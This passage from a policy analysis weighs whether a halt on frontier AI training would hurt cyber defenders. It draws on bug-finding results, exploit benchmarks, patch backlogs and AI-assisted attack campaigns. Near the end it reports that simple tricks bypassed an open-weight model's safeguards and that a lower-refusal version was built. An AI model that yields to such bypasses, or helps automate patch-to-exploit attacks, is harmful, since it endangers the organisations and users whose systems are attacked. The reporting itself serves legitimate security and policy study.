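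The teams had to adapt their systems for this work. Maintainers need reports in plain language, not the raw data that a scoring program can read. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to examine medical devices, because the software inside them usually comes only in the binary form that computers run. Binary is harder for AI models to read than source code.

Getting organisations to use the tools was harder still. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Of those that didn't sign, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission.

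### What would keep working during a halt

The finalists relied almost entirely on commercial models from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The teams spent roughly $79,000 on models, including about $55,000 on Claude. The main exception was Team Atlanta, which also used a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama trained to pick out the relevant parts of a program. These models all date from August 2025 or earlier, so they are now well behind the best available.

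Five of the seven teams spent less than a quarter of their budget for models. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones would be enough if it broke the work into small, well-defined pieces.

The contest's rules required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day of the announcement, and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* soon reported five. Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the finalists' systems as published. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now permanently hosts two projects that grew out of the contest, FuzzingBrain and Team Atlanta's OSS-CRS.

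All of these systems are harnesses, so they would keep working during a training halt as long as they had a model to call. If a company withdrew a model, defenders could often substitute another, because at least five of the seven systems used a connector that works with models from different companies.

Defenders could use an open-weight model, which no company can withdraw, but the contest provides little evidence of how well that would work, because the teams had almost no incentive to try one. Small projects would struggle with the cost. The teams' systems ran on clusters of rented computers and cost hundreds of dollars per task, while many maintainers have a single machine and almost no budget.

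## How much each new model adds to bug finding

Nobody can test the models that a halt would prevent, so past upgrades are the best guide to what defenders would lose. Premise 2 is that a better model finds bugs that current models miss. If it mostly finds the same bugs faster, or mostly writes better exploits, defenders would lose less from a halt.

### The Firefox comparison

The closest thing to a direct comparison of two models comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. A search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148. Firefox 150 then fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found, according to the Mozilla announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its programme to give Mythos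 Preview to about 50 organisations, cites this more than tenfold rise as evidence of the new model's performance.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. High severity means that something as ordinary as opening a web page could trigger the bug. An attacker would usually need to combine several of these high-severity bugs to take over a computer, because Firefox has more than one layer of protection.

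But Mozilla changed more than the model. The first 22 bugs came from a two-week search, according to VPN Central's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150* (2026). After fixing them, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system, which let a model write and run test files and discard suspected bugs it couldn't confirm. Engineers watched the harness work with Opus 4.6 and adjusted the instructions. They then ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file, and added steps for removing duplicates and tracking fixes. They switched to Mythos Preview only after making these changes. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better harness, and doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

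In the new harness, Opus 4.6 found previously unknown vulnerabilities beyond the first 22. Mozilla describes these as "an impressive amount" but gives no count. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March 2026, then jumped to 423 in April.

Mozilla's breakdown of those 423 fixes allows a rough comparison of models within one harness. Mythos Preview accounts for the 271 and about 37 more in other releases, while other models account for about 37, a ratio of roughly eight to one. But Mozilla doesn't say how much searching each model did, and engineers who have just received a much-praised new model will probably use it most.

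Mythos Preview was at a disadvantage in one respect. Mozilla had already fixed the bugs that Opus 4.6 found, so some of the easier ones were gone before Mythos Preview searched the code. A fair test would give both models the same version of Firefox, the same harness and the same budget. Mozilla did not run such a test because its aim was to fix the browser.

Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The new model's advantage therefore seems to lie in how many bugs it found and how quickly.

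### Finding bugs on a fixed budget

Other organisations found many more bugs in the same months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending rose too, because Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models for the Glasswing programme. With that much money, older models might have found many of the same bugs. Epoch AI concluded that it is unclear how much Mythos Preview improves bug discovery on a fixed budget.

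The results for curl, the file-transfer tool, support this doubt. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools. Those tools had already found a dozen or more vulnerabilities in curl, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay also warns against reading too much into the result, since curl does far less than a browser and gives attackers fewer ways in.

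AI tools had also searched curl more than Firefox. Several AI scanners had already checked curl, while Mozilla's earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false alarms for wide use. Part of the Firefox total may therefore come from this being the first thorough AI search of its code, which a somewhat older model could also have done.

The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview on finding flaws in websites, and the results are evidence of a real gain in discovery. Mythos Preview did substantially better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when the models had only the source code and could not probe the live site. XBOW still thought GPT-5.5 was the better choice for most purposes because it costs much less to run.

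Mythos Preview seems to have improved more clearly at avoiding false alarms. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 bugs in open-source software that the model had rated high-severity or critical. Anthropic reports that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% deserved the high rating. There is no matching figure for an older model from the same process, but Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, judged the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Fewer false alarms save defenders work, because an engineer has to investigate each one.

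### Can small models find the same bugs?

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing bugs, tried to reproduce some of Anthropic's showcase results with small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight models the function containing a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text), found the bug. On a subtler, 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, another operating system, only one of the eight worked out the whole problem.

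The models didn't have to search for the code, since AISLE had cut out the relevant function and explained what it did. In the OpenBSD test, the instructions also specified which part of the code to think about. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion of the experiment, pointed out that reading a whole operating system and deciding which function to suspect is a different task. Fort had acknowledged this limit himself.

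After publication, a reader noticed that one model still reported a bug in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the bug in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a bug in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A model that nearly always answers "vulnerable" is of little use, even though it will find every bug. Only one of the six models was right every time.

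Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a harder version of the test. It told Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and some open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in the files that contained the two bugs, and none correctly identified either one. AISLE later reported in *System Over Model* that its tool scanned whole codebases with small models and found the FreeBSD bug again, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE has not claimed that it found the OpenBSD bug this way.

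Both companies sell products whose value depends partly on the answer. Their different harnesses could also explain the disagreement. *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*, a second-hand summary of a further test, reports that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 found the FreeBSD bug in every attempt once a harness split the files into sections. If that result holds up, Semgrep's models were capable of finding the bug but failed because of how they searched.

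### Model against harness

*Should you care about an “AI slowdown?”* (Bianco, 2026) argues that a slowdown would hardly affect security because the newest models bring only incremental improvements. It is the 17 September newsletter of Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment company Cisco. Bianco offers no measurements, but he thinks defenders have not learned to use the models they have and would gain more from better harnesses and from basics such as knowing which machines they own.

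Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing, ran eight models on Fider, a small web application, and counted how many of 15 known vulnerabilities each one found (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*). All eight models used the same harness and had no internet access. Fider's maintainers had patched all 15 vulnerabilities after the models' training data ended. The scores give more weight to serious bugs.

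| Model | Hacktron's harness | The developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 (open-weight) | 69% | not tested |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 60% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.7 (open-weight) | 46% | not tested |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | 20% | not tested |

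A newer model is not always better for defenders. Opus 4.8 scored well below Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model from the same company, perhaps because its safeguards interfered. A better harness raised GPT-5.5's score by 40 percentage points, which is probably more than most model upgrades would add, but it raised Opus 4.8's by only three.

Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found one of the three critical bugs, and Pedhapati and colleagues conclude that a given model can't find some bugs with any harness. The test may understate how common such bugs are, because other companies' AI tools had already found all 15 bugs in it. It covers a single application, and Hacktron has an interest in showing that its harness matters.

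Defenders can also run an older model more often. Suppose it has a 10% chance of finding a particular bug each time it searches a program. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding the bug at least once in *n* searches is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 88% after 20 searches. A newer model with a 50% chance per search has about the same chance after three. The defender with the older model has to pay for 20 searches and sort through the false alarms from all of them. If the older model has no chance of finding the bug, running it more often won't help.

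### Exploits

Researchers can measure progress in writing exploits more cleanly, because they can give each model the same known bug and check whether its exploit works. Two such tests appeared in spring 2026. ExploitGym contains 898 patched vulnerabilities and gives the model two hours to use each one to gain unauthorised control, with some of the usual security protections switched off. ExploitBench contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript component, and leaves the protections on. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same two models that Mozilla used.

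| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs in Firefox | 22 | 271 | Harness, amount of searching, code already repaired |
| Exploiting ExploitGym's 898 bugs | 15 | 157 | Nothing important |
| Taking full control through ExploitBench's 41 bugs | 0 | 21 | Nothing important |

The rise is about tenfold in both Firefox and ExploitGym, but nearly all of it can be attributed to the model only in ExploitGym. In ExploitBench, every model could trigger the bugs, but the models differed in how well they could turn a crash into control of the program.

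Anthropic's staff ran the Claude models in both tests, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results. A rival model, GPT-5.5, wrote 120 working exploits in *ExploitGym*, not far behind Mythos Preview, but it took full control in only two of the 41 cases in ExploitBench. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, mostly of exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

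Hacktron's October 2026 test comes closer to a real attack. It involved PHP2Shell, a pair of critical vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 69% of websites whose language can be identified. A researcher had found them with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and someone tried to exploit them four days before they were disclosed. An exploit built for one server rarely works on another because their memory is arranged differently, so an attacker has to adapt it each time.

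Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a test of five models. Each started with the same working exploit and an isolated copy of a server running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, and had to adapt the exploit to that server and retrieve a secret file. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours for $100, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six hours for $131. The three open-weight models all failed after more than 18 hours. GLM 5.3 got the exploit working on its own machine but not against the server, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the first step.

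This trial covered one target, with one reported result per model. Hacktron also tried Mythos on a second server, and Mythos had an exploit working on a local copy in under two hours. Other people's attacks kept crashing the real server, so that trial was not controlled. Both trials compare frontier models with open-weight ones, and give little evidence of how much the next frontier model would improve on the last. A skilled attacker guiding an open-weight model might also do better than the model did alone.

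Attackers gain more than defenders from this kind of progress, but defenders benefit too. A model that can exploit a bug can prove that the bug is real, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks used the model to find minor bugs that became dangerous in combination, which helped them decide what to fix first. But defenders often don't need a finished exploit. Mozilla generally doesn't build one to judge how serious a bug is. It assumes that certain kinds of memory errors could be exploitable, and uses the time saved to find and fix more bugs.

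The latest models have improved unevenly. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own security tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have been a larger step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a sharp increase in capability over earlier models. Astra discovered several new zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices while attempting Irregular's attack challenges. If both models had the same price per token, its successful runs would also cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These results are hard to reconcile with Bianco's claim of merely incremental gains, though he was writing about what defenders can use, and OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced hacking abilities from most of them.

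### What defenders would go without

The evidence is strongest that defenders would lose out on cheaper and more accurate bug searches. They could make up some of this loss with better harnesses and repeated searches by older models. Mozilla or a large bank could probably afford this, but a volunteer who maintains a small library couldn't, and would lose more from not having the new model.

Defenders would also miss some bugs altogether. The OpenBSD bug and the critical Fider bug that only two models found suggest that models miss subtle flaws until they are good enough to find them. Nobody has measured how many such flaws there are. Anthropic accepts that generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

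Little is known about whether newer models write better patches, because these tests concentrate on finding and exploiting bugs. Mozilla needed code from more than 100 people to fix its bugs, and by late May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Defenders might therefore benefit more from better patch writing than from better bug finding.

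Premise 2 is therefore weaker for a single upgrade than it looks from the Firefox figures. The maker of the X-ray program might find eight of the nine bugs instead of six by running today's model longer and in a better harness. Next year's model would find the ninth and lower the cost, but its clearest improvement would be in turning bugs into attacks.

A halt of several years would prevent many upgrades, and their combined effect could be large. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* reported on a study published in July 2025, in which the security company Forescout tested 50 models on finding a bug in a short piece of code. About half failed, and 93% failed the harder of two exploit tasks. When Forescout tested models again in 2026, all of them completed the bug-finding tasks and half wrote working exploits. A halt in mid-2025 would have denied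 defenders most of that improvement in finding bugs, although the contest finalists had shown how much a careful harness could get out of the models of the time.

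## The delay between finding a bug and installing the fix

Premise 3 of the argument against a halt is that software makers patch the bugs a better model finds, and that users install the patches before attackers can do much damage. Finding bugs protects nobody by itself, so the less often patches are made and installed in time, the less defenders lose by going without the next model.

### From suspected bug to patch

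Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how many reported bugs get fixed. As part of Project Glasswing, it used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 the model had produced 23,019 candidates (suspected bugs not yet checked) and rated 6,202 of them high-severity or critical.

The remaining steps depend mostly on people. A security firm reproduces the bug and judges how serious it is. Someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers, who then have to write, test and release a patch. The table shows Anthropic's figures for serious bugs up to May and, from its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), for bugs of every severity up to 2 November.

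| Stage | Serious bugs, May 2026 | All bugs, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 75 | 629 |

The reported bugs include unconfirmed ones because some maintainers asked for reports that nobody had checked. In November, these unchecked reports made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports.

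Some of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a bug. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious bugs that it hadn't yet reported, more than it had reported by then.

By May, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious bugs reported to them, and Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a bug becomes public. Some maintainers fix a bug without publishing a notice about it, so Anthropic learns of the fix only by searching for it with Claude. Many maintainers also had more reports than they could handle.

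Anthropic also said a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. But that average can only include patched bugs, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported bugs, a share no higher than it had been more than five months earlier. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes minor bugs and Anthropic had kept sending new reports. Still, the share should have risen if it had been low only because the first reports were recent.

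### VulnCheck's lower count

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives a much lower number of fixes for the same date. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, only 15 more than on 8 September. Over the same two months, the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000.

Both counts come from Anthropic's own records. The 629 figure is the total on its dashboard, while VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists 7,349 findings. Most entries reveal little about the bug, although VulnCheck calls the findings public. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the bug report, which Anthropic can later use to prove that it knew about the bug on a certain date. Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends.

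Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, divides the ledger, without duplicates and withdrawn entries, into 4,866 bugs that Anthropic has reported, another 217 marked as fixed and 193 that it has yet to report. The first two groups add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. So the ledger and the dashboard show almost the same number of bugs reported to maintainers, and differ only in how many maintainers have fixed.

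Anthropic probably updates the ledger later than the dashboard. Finders conventionally wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, so that users have time to install it, and a bug patched in October would still be within that period. VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low. Its researcher Patrick Garrity found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, where makers usually publish an entry once they have a fix. Even 629 may be an undercount, because it may omit fixes that maintainers released without an advisory.

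VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the result look worse than it is, because maintainers had received reports of only about one candidate in seven. They had fixed 4% of the reported bugs by the ledger's count and 12% by the dashboard's. Both companies have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells advice on which vulnerabilities matter and Anthropic sells the model that found these candidates. But on either count, most of the reported bugs have no known fix.

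The companies also disagree about duplicates, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise therefore isn't evidence of rediscovery, in which a second party finds the same bug independently, though Garrity treats it as proof of his warning that other people would find and fix the bugs while the reports waited. Many of the duplicates were in reports Anthropic had already sent, so they gave maintainers extra work.

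The developers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which AI tools identified a bug that another researcher later found independently. Hackaday reported in November that the developers now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. An attacker could also find a bug before its fix is released, so a long queue of unreleased fixes is dangerous even if everyone who knows about the bugs keeps them secret.

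### What maintainers asked for

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to report bugs more slowly so they could design patches. Others wanted every report at once, including unchecked ones.

Anthropic's own reviewers had also fallen behind. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by 8 October its models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and people had reviewed only about 6,000. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports straight from the model to projects that sign up, with a suggested fix when there is one. *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and says the service is meant for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious bugs. Projects can pause the reports, and unchecked reports carry no 90-day deadline.

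Maintainers, rather than Anthropic, check the service's findings, so its value to them depends on how good the reports are. Penetration testers, who look for security flaws by attacking systems with permission, assessed 97 serious findings from an early version. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anthropic said that 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, rated Anthropic's reports as highly as those from people, and sometimes higher. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because engineers can use it to verify the bug immediately.

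Curl's maintainers had a much worse experience. They had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could examine, the maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

Part of the difference arises because testers check whether a program misbehaves, while maintainers also consider whether an attacker could gain anything from the bug, given how people use the software. Anthropic counts a bug as real even if the maintainer decides that it isn't worth fixing, and it acknowledges that its reports can exaggerate severity or misunderstand what a project promises to protect against. Apache POI's maintainers had dismissed some of the AI Cyber Challenge's finds on similar grounds. Some of the unpatched reports therefore don't need a patch, but a maintainer still has to read them to find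 out which.

On 2 November, 4,458 reported bugs had no known patch. If all 629 patches had come in the seven months since Project Glasswing began, maintainers would have been fixing about 90 bugs a month. At that rate they would need roughly four years to fix the rest, even if nobody reported another bug. This estimate is crude because the 4,458 include reports that maintainers will reject and bugs that have been fixed without anyone noticing. But these projects would gain little from a model that only finds more bugs.

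A training halt would not reduce their workload much either. Existing models would keep producing reports, and Anthropic already had more than 31,000 candidate bugs that outside firms had not yet reviewed.

### Companies that repair their own code

Microsoft has fixed far more bugs than all these projects together. It releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, and in 2025 it averaged about 100 a month. Hackaday, citing the security journalist Brian Krebs, reported that Microsoft released nearly 1,000 in September 2026 and more than 1,400 in October. November brought nearly 1,100 more, taking the year's total above 5,100. Microsoft attributes the volume to bug hunting with language models. It rated only 63 of November's bugs as critical, but engineers still had to fix the rest.

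Businesses using Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. That is more than three times the number of known patches from the open-source scan. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses being able to have their own staff fix their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually has to go through coordinated disclosure and wait for a volunteer.

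The 2,100 figure is Anthropic's own count of fixes made with its product, and the company doesn't say how serious the bugs were. The comparison is still useful because these customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview that was on general sale. Opus 4.7 led to thousands of repairs where engineers were ready to make them, even though volunteers couldn't keep up with the bugs found by Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use at the time.

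The first half of premise 3 therefore holds for Microsoft and for Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month. Companies like these could patch the bugs the next model finds, so a halt would deprive them of useful fixes. An overloaded volunteer project would lose much less, at least until somebody helped the volunteers catch up.

### How a patch gives away the bug

The second half of premise 3 concerns users. A new patch protects them only once they install it. Until then, its release puts them at greater risk, because attackers can use the patch to find the bug.

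Comparing the old and new versions of a program to find the bug that was fixed used to take a skilled person a lot of tedious work. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that AI models are well suited to this task because they have little to read, mainly the two versions and the maker's notes on what changed. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says attackers still mostly go after "known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale (Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*).

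This means that better bug finding by defenders can increase the danger to anyone who patches slowly. If every patch reaches a machine after the same delay, then

*open n-days = patches published per month × months of delay*.

A clinic three months behind on Microsoft's updates would have been missing about 300 fixes at any time in 2025. With the same delay in mid-November 2026, it would be missing about 3,500 fixes from the September, October and November releases, though many would be for products it doesn't use. Attackers would have more than ten times as many published fixes to study.

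Attackers also ignore most n-days. Hackaday reported that by November 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had listed as exploited only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities added to the CVE catalogue that year. Garrity found evidence of attacks on just two of the 442 credited to Anthropic. These figures include only attacks that somebody noticed, and some of the bugs are very new. For now, though, they suggest that a clinic could avoid most of the danger by installing a small number of fixes quickly. That would become harder if AI made it easy to write an exploit for every patch.

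Whether finding a bug helps the slow clinic depends on whether attackers would have found it anyway. If a criminal would soon have discovered the X-ray bug, the patch gives the clinic a way to protect itself. But the patch puts the clinic in danger for three months, until the clinic installs it, if nobody else would have found the bug for ten years. Once the patch is installed, the clinic is safer in both cases. For the owner of a machine that never gets updates, a published patch brings only risk.

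### How long users take, and how long attackers take

Attackers need far less time to exploit a vulnerability than organisations take to patch it. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch even vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

On 27 August 2026, PaperCut, which makes printer management software, published an advisory about its products. Four days later an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began trying to exploit two vulnerabilities in those products with AI's help. GreyNoise, a security company that runs sensors across the internet to attract and record attacks, had been tracking the attacker's server since July and reconstructed what happened.

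The attacker started with an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on 31 August and downloaded the advisory and the software versions from before and after the patch. Just over an hour later, the AI agents were comparing the versions and developing exploits, which they tested on patched and unpatched servers. The attacker also built a practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server and eight fake users. At 18:39, just under four hours after the start, the agents ran commands on a real organisation's server in Australia. They had full administrative control of its network a little over two hours later.

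The main campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the installations were in education.

An organisation that installed the patch within four days would have escaped the attack, but one that took a week would have been too late. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full administrative control at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker did not follow up on many of the other break-ins straight away. In at least one case, a web firewall, which blocks suspicious requests, stopped the attack even though the target appeared vulnerable.

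A person directed this campaign, and the agents stopped at one point to ask permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, an investigation by another security company, found that the techniques were familiar. The AI added persistence by keeping track of which targets had failed and why, improving the tools, and trying again. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, inside a harness made by OpenAI. Because the model already exists, a training halt would not stop attackers from repeating the attack.

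On 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a system with even less human involvement. Google's investigators had found a group of AI agents called exploit_agent on a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. The agents used several models, including frontier models and others that ran on the operator's own computers. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes how the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it. Google said it had not previously seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities without human involvement.

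It is unclear how well exploit_agent works. The server held data stolen from victims, and its records suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. But *exploit_agent*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, points out that Google has not given the number of victims or established that exploit_agent stole all of the data. A comment in one of the server's files called the project a pilot. Google also found that attack systems of this general kind give up stealth for speed, which makes them easier to detect.

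AI models also write many exploits that fail. After PHP's developers released patches for the two PHP2Shell vulnerabilities on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that didn't work, but defenders still had to check each one.

Even installing a patch immediately is sometimes too late. Amazon's decoy servers recorded the early attempt to exploit PHP2Shell before a patch was available. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The only complete protection against such attacks is for someone to find and fix the bug first, which the next model might have helped with.

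Some defenders have tried to match the attackers' pace. In November, CISA gave US federal agencies three days to patch an OpenSSH vulnerability. Amazon advises organisations to install critical fixes on internet-facing systems within hours.

Makers can install a fix for their users when the software updates itself. In October a researcher showed that eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the certificates browsers use to confirm a website's identity, had created secret keys that anyone could guess, including the number 4. Google blocked the affected certificates in Chrome within two hours of the report, and Mozilla blocked them in under three, Hackaday reported. Other software took longer. Programs written in the language Go, for example, were protected only after their developers rebuilt them with a new release.

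At the other extreme, a flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software dating back to at least 2010 lets an attacker within radio range take over a home router. Broadcom issued an incomplete fix in 2018. In October 2026 the researcher Quentin Kaiser showed that equipment supplied by three of Belgium's four major internet providers was still vulnerable, and estimated that more than 1.5 million devices were affected in Belgium alone. Using a better model to find the same bug again would not help the owners of those devices.

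### Whether AI can shorten the delays

Opponents of a halt can reply that newer models write patches as well as find bugs, and that the queue of unfixed bugs might shrink if those patches were good enough. Anthropic says there are now too few people to check and report bugs and to design and deploy the fixes.

Existing models already do some of this work. Claude Security, for example, proposes fixes for its customers to start from. But writing a patch often takes less time than checking it. Tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, so a volunteer has to work out whether it fixes the cause and whether it breaks something else. If the patch is wrong, the volunteer has wasted that time, and a careless volunteer might publish a change that draws attackers to a bug it hasn't removed.

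A halt would therefore do some damage here that isn't visible in the number of unfixed bugs. Maintainers have little use for more bug reports at present, but they could use patches they could trust after a quick look, and a later model might write them. Developers might also get such patches without new training, by having existing models test one another's patches more thoroughly. Shellphish's system in the contest did something similar with older tools when it fuzzed the programs it had patched.

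Faster patch writing would help users less, because it shortens the wait for a patch but not the time users then take to install it. If software makers published fixes sooner and more often while users kept to their old schedules, attackers would have more patches to study and just as long to exploit the bugs they reveal. Administrators often delay an update to check that it won't break the systems their organisation depends on, and more fixes mean more testing. AI agents could help with that testing. Google argues that defenders will need such agents to keep up, though it sells AI security products.

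Much of the delay in installing fixes has causes that no AI model would remove. The small practice in the X-ray example waits until October because its contractor next visits then. The practice could turn on automatic updates or pay for monthly visits whether or not AI companies were training new models.

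## Who would keep improving during a halt, and which defenders would lose most

Waiting for its contractor is riskier for the small practice if attackers improve in the meantime. According to premise 4, they would, because law-abiding companies would obey a halt and attackers would find workarounds. How much each workaround helps attackers depends on whether it needs new frontier training, which a halt might stop, and whether defenders could use it too.

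| How attackers could improve | Needs new frontier training? | Open to defenders? |
|---|---|---|
| Better harnesses for existing models | No | Yes |
| Further training of a published open-weight model | No, a much smaller run is enough | Yes, if the halt allows it |
| Stealing the parameters of a finished model | No | Only if its developer gives them access |
| New open-weight models from countries outside the halt | Yes | Yes |
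| Secret training by a state | Yes | No |

### Improving without a new frontier model

The engineer Niels Provos put two commercial models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in a harness and reproduced findings of the stronger Mythos Preview, according to a review by Aspen Digital, a US technology policy group. Attackers could do similar work throughout a halt. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that tests of a model alone understate the danger, which comes from the model, harness and tools together. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services, but the PaperCut attacker did combine a DeepSeek model with an OpenAI harness, which supports its claim. Harnesses lend little support to premise 4, though, because defenders can build them too.

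Attackers can also alter an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of a model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in August. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers also made a version that refused less and still did most normal tasks.

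These changes make a model more obedient but not more skilled. To make it more skilled, an attacker would have to train it further on hacking tasks. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3's security skills emerged in post-training, the later stage of training in which developers refine a model. Someone with enough computing power might therefore continue the post-training themselves, and a halt on only the largest training runs would not cover that.

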